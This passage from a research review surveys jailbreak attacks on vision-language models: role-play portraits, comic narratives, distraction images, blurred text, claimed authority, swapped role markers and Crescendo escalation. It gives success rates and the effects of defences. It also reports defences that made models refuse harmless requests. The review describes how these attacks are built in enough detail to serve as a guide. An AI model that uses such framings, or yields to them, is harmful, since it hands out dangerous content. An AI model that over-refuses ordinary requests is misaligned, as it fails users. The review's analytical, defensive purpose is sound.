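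This control both removes the portrait and moves the words out of the image. A further experiment by Ma and colleagues on the JailBreakV questions helps separate the effects of these two changes, because it kept the question inside the image and removed or replaced the other elements. The table below combines the two sets of results.

| Model | Plain question, typed | Character and question, typed | Character description and question, printed in the image | The same, with a portrait |
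|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.75% | 24.75% | 27.50% | 38.00% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.00% | 2.50% | 19.25% | 29.50% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.00% | 28.25% | 28.00% | 31.25% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 8.25% | 27.50% | 19.00% | 28.25% |
| Average | 10.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 31.8% |

Printing the words in the image instead of typing them raised the success rate by less than 3 points on average, but the rate rose by about 17 points on Qwen-VL-Chat and fell by 8.5 on InternVL. Adding the portrait raised the rate on every model, by about 8 points on average. The gain on OmniLMM was only 3 points and is weak evidence, because the paper reports two rates for the full attack on that model (28.50% and 31.25%) that differ by nearly as much.

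The content of the portrait mattered too. When Ma and colleagues used a picture of a harmless person but kept the description of the disreputable one, the average fell to 16.6%, lower than with no portrait. The printed words were the same, so hiding them cannot explain the drop. A portrait that contradicts the description may weaken the role.

The researchers also looked for a single character that would work for every question. The one they selected using LLaVA-1.6 succeeded 45% of the time on that model, more often than characters tailored to each question, and 24.5% to 33% of the time on the other three open models. A pictured character can therefore be reused across questions, and it transfers between models far better than the early optimised images did, presumably because any model that can read the picture can recognise the role.

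Safeguards aimed at images only slightly reduced the role-play attack's success. A system prompt warning the model about malicious content in images and text lowered the attack's average success rate from 30.1% to 24.3%, while FigStep's fell from 19.9% to 10.3%. In another defence, the model checks its own answer and, if it finds the answer unsafe, writes a caption for the image and answers again from the caption alone. This lowered the role-play attack's success rate only to 25.6%. The check may have missed many harmful answers, or the captions may still have conveyed the role.

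### A story in comic form

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) uses a fictional scene instead of a portrait. Its test set, ComicJailbreak, consists of three-panel comics. The first two panels introduce a character and a situation, and the third contains the request as short text within the scene. The typed prompt asks the model to act as the comic's writer and complete the story. The comics come in five kinds, meant to elicit an article, code, a set of instructions, a social media post or a speech.

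The researchers made 1,167 comics from 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, using as many of the five kinds as suited each request. They tested 20 models, six of them commercial. They compared the comics with the plain typed request, a typed jailbreak that combines a role with instructions not to refuse, and the request printed over three unrelated pictures. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful.

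The headline rates exceed 90% for several models, but a request counted as successful if any of its comics worked, so each request had up to five chances with comics and only one with a typed attack. The article comic alone is a fairer comparison because every request has one and it was also tried only once.

| Model | Plain request | Typed jailbreak | Request on an unrelated picture | Article comic | Any comic |
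|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 86.0% | 3.0–5.5% | 64.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 61.5% | 3.5–4.0% | 78.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0% | 21.0% | 8.0–10.5% | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5% | 6.0% | 3.0–5.0% | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 7.5% | 2.0–2.5% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 2.0–3.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% |

A single comic was very effective on the three Gemini models. It added little or nothing on the GPT-5 models, and much of the headline rate comes from having several attempts. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the typed jailbreak did worse than a plain request while the comic still worked, so resistance to a familiar typed jailbreak does not guarantee resistance to a story. On the older open models, the typed jailbreak worked better than the comic. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave harmful answers to 95.5% of the typed jailbreaks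 and 72.0% of the article comics.

People who checked a sample of answers to harmful requests found that the judges' majority vote had missed 18.3% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the others. Errors of that size would not account for the gap between the Gemini and GPT-5 models.

To test whether the drawings mattered, Tan and colleagues rewrote the comics as typed stories and tried them on three open models. They also tried the reworded requests with no story, and allowed each of the three versions up to five attempts per request.

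| Model | No story | Typed story | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

On average, the typed story added 51 points and the drawing added another 5. The drawing's effect ranged from a loss of 7 points on Gemma to a gain of 20 on Llama. Tan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the weakness to the story and the invitation to continue it. Removing either of the opening panels hardly changed the results, so very little story is needed.

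Two models also refused fewer harmless requests on the same sensitive topics when the requests appeared in comics. Qwen2.5-VL 72B refused 34% of them when they were typed plainly but at most 6% in any one kind of comic. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% when they were typed, 29% to 36% when they were printed over an unrelated picture, and at most 8% in a comic. The story seems to make these models more willing to answer in general, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Of the 20 models, harmful comics succeeded least often against GPT-5 mini, which also refused the most harmless requests, with 25% refused in at least one comic.

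Tan and colleagues tried three defences. AdaShield adds a written instruction to examine the image and text step by step and refuse if they are harmful. Attack-as-Defense combines a safety instruction with small changes to the image meant to trigger caution. Both reduced harmful answers on most models, by more than 80% in relative terms on the largest Qwen3-VL models, but the Gemini models remained vulnerable. Both defences also caused severe over-refusal. On five open models, the share of harmless requests refused in at least one comic rose by more than 80 percentage points, and some small models responded with an apology when the request in a comic was how to introduce oneself. Self-reflection, in which the model reviews its answer and rewrites it if necessary, caused almost no extra refusals but prevented few harmful answers.

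### Scenes written by an attacking model

People designed the portraits and comics to test role-play. It would be better evidence of role-play's strength if automated attacks that were free to choose any strategy also settled on it. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had one vision-language model write the text and picture description for each attack, then revise them after seeing the target's answer. The method succeeded on 94 of 100 requests against MiniGPT-4, an older open model that already gave harmful answers to 35 plain requests.

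The supplement to *IDEATOR* (2025) lists role-play and emotional manipulation among the strategies that emerged, but gives no count for role-play. Its three examples from the harder part of the resulting test set involve a researcher, a fantasy scene and a historical novel. Three chosen examples cannot show how common these scenes are. The attacking model's instructions had suggested role-play, so the strategy did not emerge unprompted.

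The text alone succeeded on 86 requests, the picture alone on 85 and the two together on 94. As with the comics, the text alone achieved most of the combined attack's success. AdaShield again had limited effect on the combined attack, lowering its success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 94% to 84%, compared with a drop from 69% to 37% for FigStep.

### A stronger role or better-hidden words

An image might help an attack by making the role more vivid or coherent. A simpler explanation is that the image takes suspicious words out of the typed text, where safety training works best.

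Hiding a request in an image is not enough by itself to raise the success rate much. When Ma and colleagues moved plain questions into an image without adding a character, average success barely changed, going from 10.0% to 9.3% on the JailBreakV questions and from 12.4% to 12.7% on HarmBench. In Tan and colleagues' tests, printing requests over unrelated pictures lowered success on all six commercial models. Hiding the text may still help when the prompt includes a role-play. It seems to have helped on Qwen-VL-Chat, where the role-play failed when typed but worked when printed in an image without a portrait.

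*A Thousand Words or An Image* (Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar, 2025) also gives some reason to doubt that pictures make a role more vivid to a model. The study gave five models 40 harmless personas, such as a chef from Paris, as either a written description or a picture. For the four models compared directly, a judge model preferred the answers based on the written persona about 98% of the time or more. However, the written description was a full paragraph and may have given the models more information. When the researchers printed a one-line description inside the picture, three models kept to the persona more consistently than they did with the typed paragraph. Printed words may therefore convey a role better than a face does, although a model that plays a character well will not necessarily comply with harmful requests.

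A cleaner test would separately vary whether the role and the request are typed or placed in the image, giving four arrangements. If the picture strengthens the role, the jailbreak should succeed more often when only the role moves into the image. If the picture merely hides words, it should succeed more often when only the request moves. Ma and colleagues and Tan and colleagues compared only the all-typed and all-image arrangements, not the two mixed ones.

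The portrait experiment comes closest to isolating the picture's effect, because it changed the picture while keeping the question in the image. It suggests that the portrait contributed about 8 points on four open models that are now old. Tan and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for the comics, such as removing the drawings from the same panels and leaving the words in place. The 20 points that the comic added on Llama could therefore come from the drawings or from moving the words out of typed text.

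## Distraction framings that hide a request inside another task

A distraction framing hides a request inside another task. For example, a user might ask the model to mark a pupil's cookery test and correct the wrong answers, where one of the questions is how to make tomato soup. The recipe then appears among the corrections as a by-product of the marking. In a role-play, by contrast, the model would still be answering the request itself.

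Hiding a request inside another task also changes what counts as a complete answer. A refusal is a normal reply to a direct request for a harmful recipe, but when the request is part of a test the model has been asked to mark, refusing leaves the test unmarked. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks therefore favours writing the recipe.

*Guarding the Guardrails* classifies these framings as "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment". The class includes innocuous instructions that compete with the harmful one, requests recast as mathematics or broken into fragments, programming tasks that do the harm indirectly, and very long prompts that hide the request. Unlike a programming task, which replaces the original task, a long prompt still requires the model to answer the original question but makes it harder to notice. Most distraction attacks on vision-language models rely on this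 kind of clutter, so they fit the original definition only loosely.

### Three meanings of "attention"

Researchers often write that a distracting prompt draws a model's attention away from safety, but they use the word in three senses.

In Liu and colleagues' term "attention shifting", "attention" means the task the prompt sets. Anyone can identify that task from the prompt, without measuring anything inside the model.

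In a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, attention is a calculation. When the model processes a token, it gives each token it can draw on a relevance score s and converts the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It then uses the weights to average the information stored at those tokens. The weights add up to 1, so a thousand image tokens take some weight from the rest of the prompt.

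The third sense is an analogy with human concentration. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) borrows psychology's cognitive load theory, which holds that people judge less well when a task exceeds their working memory. It tested two text-only models with either concise prompts or long ones with several parts and redundant background. With the long prompts, refusals fell from 21.54% to 4.04% on a 14-billion-parameter model and from 29.23% to 0.58% on a 32-billion-parameter one. The effect is large, but a change in behaviour alone does not show what caused it. *GAMBIT* (2026) turns the analogy into a formula with a fixed budget of cognitive resources, discussed under "Why these framings weaken refusals". A transformer applies the same operations to every token however difficult the text is, so "overload" explains nothing without some further mechanism.

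In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn the request into a complicated diagram and ask the model to analyse it. In two open models, they added up the attention weights from the first token of the answer to the system prompt. With the attack diagrams, this sum was close to zero in nearly every layer. The weight on the image was up to six times the weight on the system prompt, a ratio about ten times higher than for text prompts.

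This is weaker evidence of distraction than it looks. A large image adds many tokens, which lowers the system prompt's share of attention whether or not the image is harmful. Refusals also come mostly from training, so a model can ignore its system prompt and still refuse. The measurement shows only that low attention weights accompany the attack, not that they cause it to succeed.

### Hiding a request among pictures

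*Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known distraction attack on vision-language models. The paper's "distraction hypothesis" is that complex images overload the model and weaken its defences.

To build the attack, the researchers use another language model to split the harmful request into sub-questions, which they turn into pictures of text. They add photographs chosen to differ as much as possible from the request and from each other. The typed prompt, harmless in itself, gives the model a role, asks it to deal with all the sub-questions together, and falsely suggests that the photographs may be useful.

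The researchers tested 750 harmful requests on four commercial models. The average success rate was 52.40%, ranging from 42.24% on GPT-4o to 64.11% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they counted a request as successful if any of several runs worked, the average rose to 74.10%. An earlier attack that uses harmful pictures averaged about 10% on the same requests. Success depended heavily on the subject of the request. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 70.77% for financial requests but about 15% for those involving self-harm or cruelty to animals.

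The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, are more informative than the averages. All the ablations used GPT-4o.

| Contents of the image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The whole request | 3.20% |
| The request split into three sub-questions | 18.80% |
| The same, with random noise | 20.00% |
| The same, with one photograph repeated | 24.66% |
| The same, with similar photographs | 32.53% |
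| The same, with contrasting photographs | 43.73% |

Splitting the request raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points, and the contrasting photographs added another 25. With the role and the false hint removed from the typed prompt, the attack using the full image succeeded 32.00% of the time. Restoring the role added nearly 8 points, so the attack relies partly on role-play.

Yang, Fan and colleagues say their method disperses the model's attention, but they did not measure attention weights. They measured success rates and a "distraction distance", which adds up how far apart the request and the photographs are according to CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text.

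### Distraction or an unfamiliar input

Safety training probably includes few images that mix fragments of a question with unrelated photographs, so the attack might work because the input is unfamiliar, not because it overloads the model. Yang, Fan and colleagues barely distinguish these two explanations, since they also describe their images as outside the training distribution.

Their controls rule out some explanations. Noise takes up as much of the image as photographs do and is at least as strange, yet it added only about one point, so a larger image or just any kind of strangeness is not enough. The comparison between similar and contrasting photographs is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the similar ones for their resemblance to the harmful request, which may have revealed its subject. A mix of contrasting photographs is probably also less familiar to the model than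 a set of related ones.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, replaced the photographs with pictures of unrelated questions. On the same 750 requests, average success across six models was 54.3%, compared with 45.4% for the photographs, so the attack does not need visual variety. When the researchers left the request whole among the unrelated questions instead of splitting it into pieces, the attack consistently failed on the open models used in this test. The unrelated content seems to work by making the pieces harder to connect, and does little to hide a request that the model can read in one place.

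*Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the photographs more directly. Its attack damages the text of a request, then asks the model to restore the request and answer it. The researchers tried this with no extra pictures, with unrelated photographs, and with generated pictures related to the harmful subject. The table gives averages over the seven models they tested in all three conditions.

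| Where the damaged request appeared | No extra pictures | Unrelated pictures | Related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in typed text | 73.8% | 73.8% | 85.0% |
| Partly typed, partly in the image | 87.3% | 82.0% | 89.2% |

Unrelated pictures did not help on average, and related ones did better on every model. The contrast between photographs in the 2025 study would predict the opposite. Reza and colleagues conclude that related pictures distract more effectively, but the pictures may instead help the model work out what the damaged text means.

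Individual models also differed widely from the average for typed requests. Adding unrelated pictures raised success by 22.8 points on GPT-5.4 nano and lowered it by 24.7 on Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang, Feng and colleagues offer a possible reason in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). They attached a plain white image to 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests and tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and clearly more permissive in 7. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings.

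Testing both sets of requests allowed the researchers to separate two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures how high the threshold for refusing is. On one version of LLaVA-1.5, the blank image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.1 in both cases, so the model distinguished the requests as well as before, but c rises from about 0.26 to 1.11, which means the model was much more willing to answer both kinds.

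A distracted model should become worse at recognising harm, which would lower d′. The blank image clearly lowered d′ in only 8 of the 22 settings. Yang, Fan and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results can't show whether the photographs impaired recognition or made GPT-4o more willing to answer in general. Every version in their ablations included an image, so the comparisons don't confuse the effect of distracting content with the effect of adding any image. A study that compares a typed request with the same request plus distracting pictures needs a blank image as a third condition to separate these effects.

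Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested the role of attention by blocking later tokens from attending to the image tokens. This partly or fully removed the change in refusals in four of five models. In most of their tests, the image came after the request, so it could not have affected how the model first processed the request, yet refusals still changed. At least for a blank image, then, the effect arises after that initial processing, when the model selects its response.

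### A task that a refusal leaves unfinished

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attention-Transfer Attack, which is closer to the original idea of distraction. It places the request inside a task that calls for contrasting answers. For example, a good reply to a request for opposing views on putting sugar in tomato soup would argue both for and against it. When the request is harmful, one answer can be safe and the other harmful, and a plain refusal does not complete the task.

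The framing is typed text and needs no image. The "attention" in its name refers to the task, and the researchers did not measure attention weights. They attribute its success to how training scores answers, an argument that belongs under "Why these framings weaken refusals".

The paper combines this framing with other techniques but also reports it alone on six open models.

| Model | No attack | Attention-Transfer Attack |
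|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 65.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| Average | 17.5% | 63.3% |

All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each model was tested on only 40 requests, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The average gain of 46 points is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

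The researchers also compared the original wording with four variants on two newer models. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 80% to 90% on Grok-2 Vision and from 55% to 67.5% on Llama 4 Scout. The paper's text gives a rate of at least 80% for both models, which is inconsistent with its table for Llama. The results still support the narrower claim that the attack does not depend on one exact wording, so a defence that only recognises familiar phrases would work poorly against it.

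### When the task is too difficult

Every framing of this kind has to meet two conditions. The model must understand enough of the request to answer it, and must then answer instead of refusing:

chance of success = chance that the model understands × chance that it answers if it understands

Suppose a model always understands a plain request but answers it only 5% of the time. A moderately confusing version might lower understanding to 80% but raise the chance of an answer, when the model does understand, to 60%, for a success rate of 48%. If a very confusing version lowers understanding to 10%, success cannot exceed 10% even if the model never refuses.

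Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, found this pattern with blurred text. They put 770 harmful requests into a role-play template, rendered the prompts as images, and varied the sharpness. The attacks almost never succeeded when the text was illegible, succeeded most often when it was hard to read but legible, and succeeded less often when it was clear. The success rate peaked at 42.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0% for the typed prompts, and at 67.4% on the largest Qwen3-VL model, compared with 31.4%.

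They also padded the hard-to-read images to take up as many tokens as the clear ones. The attack success rate on Qwen3-VL stayed at 69.4%, so a shortage of image tokens does not explain the result. To test whether unfamiliarity explained it, they projected the model's internal representations onto a two-dimensional map, where the hard-to-read images overlapped with clear ones. Such maps discard most of the information, so this is a weak test.

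Song and colleagues call the cause "cognitive overload", but they measured reading accuracy, internal representations and success rates, not attention weights. Telling the model to transcribe the text, assess it and only then respond lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 67.4% to 4%. Overload would explain this drop, but the instruction also told the model to refuse harmful text, which could account for much of it. Reading difficult text is also not a separate task, and the difficulty had little effect alone. Without the role-play template, the success rate on Qwen3-VL rose only from 3.1% with clear images to 11.7% with hard-to-read ones.

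Attacks that do add a task show the same limit. Yang, Fan and colleagues found that splitting a request into six parts instead of three raised the success rate from 18.80% to 29.86%, but splitting it into nine lowered it to 27.46%. Reza and colleagues found that moderate damage to the text increased success and heavy damage reduced it. In *StructBreak*, the success rate fell sharply when the diagram was very simple or the model could not read it.

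A model that does not understand a request may give a muddled answer instead of refusing. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that mPLUG-Owl2, one of the weaker models they tested, sometimes repeated itself or replied "Yes and No" to the Attention-Transfer Attack. When they re-tested the 2025 picture attack, an automatic judge counted an average of 31.2% of the answers as harmful. Human judges, who assessed whether each answer fulfilled the request, counted only 7.7%. Many answers apparently contained something the automatic judge flagged but did not give the attacker what they had requested. The re-test was small, and the researchers were promoting a rival attack, but the gap is a reason for caution about reported success rates when a model receives a request in pieces.

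### Larger and newer models

If the model's comprehension limits these attacks, they should work better on more capable models, at least until safety training catches up. Reza and colleagues tested two families of open models in several sizes. The table compares their own attack, which uses related pictures, with the 2025 picture attack and an older attack that reverses the letters of the request.

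| Model | 2025 picture attack | Reversed letters | Damaged text with related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 38.1% | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.3% | 12.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% | 25.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 7.5% | 26.0% | 98.7% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 56.8% | 1.5% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 56.3% | 12.3% | 92.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.3% | 20.9% | 92.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.7% | 23.5% | 93.6% |
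| InternVL3.5-38B | 55.2% | 26.1% | 94.9% |

Greater model ability helps an attacker only when weaker models lack the ability to follow the prompt. The reversed-letter attack succeeded more often on larger models in both families, as expected if the smallest models can't decode the text. The damaged-text attack also did better on larger models. The picture attack, whose sub-questions are in plain language, showed no such trend, and its success rate fell to 7.5% on the largest Qwen3.5 model.

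*StructBreak* claims that stronger models are more vulnerable, but its results don't establish that trend. Its diagrams succeeded on 95% of 100 requests with GPT-5, 93% with GPT-4o and 90% with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ by two requests, and the diagrams also succeeded on 95% with the older Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers had kept only diagrams that already worked on a test model, and three of the six models in the results had served as test models. Each diagram also had up to three attempts. The high rates do show that GPT-5 was vulnerable to the selected diagrams.

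The 2025 picture attack has mostly weakened on newer commercial models. Reza and colleagues measured success rates of 7.6% on GPT-5.4 mini, 5.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The best versions of their own attack reached 78.8%, 39.3% and 98.8% on the same models. These are small, fast models, so the results do not show how the companies' flagship models would respond.

The comparison also favours the new attack, which had five attempts per request, compared with one for the picture attack, and used a system prompt that told the model to disregard safety. This is a form of privilege escalation, since users of an ordinary chatbot cannot set the system prompt. With milder wording in both the system prompt and the attack, average success on four models fell from 93.1% to 85.7%, so most of the effect did not depend on the most aggressive instructions.

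Reported success rates for the same attack vary widely between laboratories. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that the 2025 picture attack succeeded 38.53% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, while Reza and colleagues found 0.67% on the same model with the same 750 requests. The two teams used different judge models, and other settings may have differed too. The gap, about 38 percentage points, is more than twice the largest average difference that Chen, Xu and colleagues report between the picture attack and their own attack.

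## Escalation through claimed authority and through gradual steps

Researchers use "escalation" for two kinds of jailbreak. In privilege escalation, the user claims a special authority or mode in a single prompt, as in the "head chef mode" example. In gradual escalation, the user moves a conversation towards the harmful request over several turns, and need not claim any authority. To get a soup recipe this way, someone might ask about the history of soup in a region, then about one of the soups in the model's reply, and finally about the amount of each ingredient.

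### What the term borrows from computer security

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining rights that the system did not give you. An operating system keeps a record of each account's permissions and checks it before opening a file or running a command. An attacker who gets past this check can do things that were impossible before. The "sudo mode" pattern in the early templates is named after a command that runs a program with an administrator's rights.

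A language model keeps no record of administrator rights, so a prompt that claims them only adds words to the input. The attacker gains no account, file or setting. The model could already produce the answer, and the claim changes only how it interprets the request. A claimed mode may also work once and fail on the next try, whereas real administrator rights work until someone revokes them. If the model can use tools, the access controls on those tools still apply regardless of the prompt.

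*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how far the system's designer trusts its source. Under this definition, a claim of importance within an instruction does not raise its privilege.

### How models learn whose instructions come first

Chat software labels each message with a role, and model developers train models to rank these roles in an order called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from the company that provides the model, and developer messages come from whoever builds an application on it. Tool messages contain material such as search results, which anyone might have written.

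Guo and colleagues define it with sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose a developer message requires the model to answer only in French, and the user asks for a soup recipe. A recipe written in French satisfies both. If the user insists on English, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the demand for English. Adding "I am the developer" should make no difference, because the sentence is still in the user's message.

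The same reasoning applies to images. An image that the user uploads is part of the user's message, so text in it should have no more authority than text the user types. A screenshot of a settings page with the safety rules switched off does not change the model's actual settings. Text in an image that a tool fetched from a website should have even less authority.

The model must also decide whether a piece of text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, the same email is information in one conversation but in another implies an instruction to share project details that the system prompt protects. Text in a picture raises the same problem, since a user may want the model to translate a sign or follow it.

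An operating system enforces its ranking of privileges with a check, but a model has only a trained tendency to follow a ranking of instructions. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request, which then overrides the system's constraint. One remedy listed in *IH-Benchmark* (2026) is to add a vector for the speaker's role to the embedding of every input token. A fake system message typed by a user would still carry the user's vector.

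Most of the recent work uses reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used another model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt, then rewarded the model in training for working out which instruction should take priority. Guo and colleagues used simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, so that a short program could grade each answer. An attacking model wrote the conflicting user message and revised it against the current version of the model in training. Some tasks penalised refusal, and when the researchers left those out, a score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

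The training raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. One test used an attack that was not in the training, a fake system message that gave authority to the attacker, and the trained model resisted this better too. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. They broke 36.2% of the tasks on the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, but only 11.7% on the trained one, with an average of 52.

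These tasks involve passwords and word lists. The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, so it applies to a harmful request only if a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training tasks are all text, so the results do not show whether the model ranks text in an image correctly.

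Plain claims of authority are a weak attack. They did poorly against GPT-4 in 2023, and privilege escalation succeeded only 11.0% of the time in a human red-teaming exercise discussed under "What combining framings adds".

### Changing the markers themselves

Typing a claim to a higher role doesn't change the real role markers in the prompt. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) changed the markers without rewording the request. They swapped the user and assistant labels, so that the model wrote its reply in the user's role. They also moved the image placeholder from its usual position to the end of the question or the start of the answer. These three image positions and a version with no image, each with normal and swapped roles, gave eight arrangements.

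The table shows success rates on 520 harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Arrangement | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image, usual roles | 0.77% | 26.73% | 5.77% |
| No image, swapped roles | 7.50% | 66.35% | 61.35% |
| Image in its usual place, usual roles | 6.15% | 59.04% | 1.35% |
| Image after the question, usual roles | 7.69% | 85.00% | 3.65% |
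| Image after the question, swapped roles | 30.00% | 46.73% | 61.92% |
| Image in the answer, usual roles | 31.73% | 66.73% | 50.96% |
| Image in the answer, swapped roles | 32.01% | 71.73% | 58.27% |

Shayegani and colleagues conclude that developers align the assistant's role much more thoroughly than the user's, and that refusals depend on the layout the model was trained on. The picture's content made almost no difference, with nearly identical results for a picture of firearms and one of flowers.

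They also report that combining the two alterations always raises success. On these requests, this holds when success is measured by searching for stock refusal phrases, but not when it is measured with Llama Guard. With the image after the question, swapping the roles on LLaVA raised the success rate from 87.69% to 93.46% by the phrase search but lowered it from 85.00% to 46.73% by Llama Guard. Many of the extra successes counted by the phrase search were probably answers that neither refused nor said anything harmful.

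To see what the alterations did inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average internal activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, r, is known as the refusal direction. If a is the average shift that an alteration causes, then

shift away from refusal = −(a · r) ÷ ‖r‖²

and a value of 1 means that the shift covers the whole distance from a typical harmful prompt to a typical harmless one. On Qwen, a combined alteration came close to 1 in the middle layers. The researchers calculated a only from prompts on which the attack had worked, so the figure describes successful attacks and not the average effect of the alteration.

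Users of a commercial chatbot normally cannot make these changes, because the company's software adds the markers. People who run an open model can.

As a remedy, Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless instructions in all eight arrangements, training them to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest normally. The average attack success rate, over both judges and every arrangement except the plain request, fell from 21.25% to 0% on Qwen, from 75.04% to 2.60% on LLaVA and from 47.38% to 2.31% on Phi. The side effects were modest and varied by model. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 1.92% to 5.00% on LLaVA and from 1.92% to 5.96% on Phi, but fell on Qwen. LLaVA's accuracy on a test of questions about pictures dropped by almost 5 points, while Phi's rose by 9. The models were trained and tested on the same eight arrangements, so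 the results provide little evidence about other changes to the layout.

### Crescendo and the gradual approach

The instruction hierarchy is less effective against gradual escalation, because each message can be an ordinary request from a user who claims no special rank. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) tested the best-known version, Crescendo, on chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini. The attacker sends only text, starting with a general question related to the topic and building each later message on the model's last reply. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

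They tested the effect of the earlier turns on Llama 2 70B with a mild example. The goal was a paragraph containing a swear word. They asked first for a short history of English swearing, then for the history of one word, and finally for a paragraph using that word, which they referred to only as "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually opened a refusal.

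| Messages sent | Estimated compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third with the word named | under 1% |

The last message was the same in the third and fourth rows, so the difference came from the context and not from another attempt. In the final row, naming the word made the model refuse even after the full build-up, so the attack also depended on the offending word coming from the model's own text. These results come from one example on one old model.

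Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack, with up to ten rounds per conversation and ten conversations per request. When the model refused a question, the software deleted it from the conversation and tried another wording. Across 50 requests, the attack succeeded in an average of 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4. For 98.0% of the requests, at least one of the ten conversations succeeded.

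Defences built for single prompts may not stop such conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that had cut the average success rate of a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. However, the two figures do not reflect equal effort, because Crescendo had up to ten turns and ten chances to retract a question.

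### Conversations that include pictures

*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed three-turn conversation about a picture with the harmful request printed under it. The first turn was harmless, the second introduced a fictional scenario, and the third asked for what the caption described. By the third turn, the attack succeeded on 91.50% of requests with LLaVA-7B and 77.31% with GPT-4o. The success rate rose between the second and third turns on all five models.

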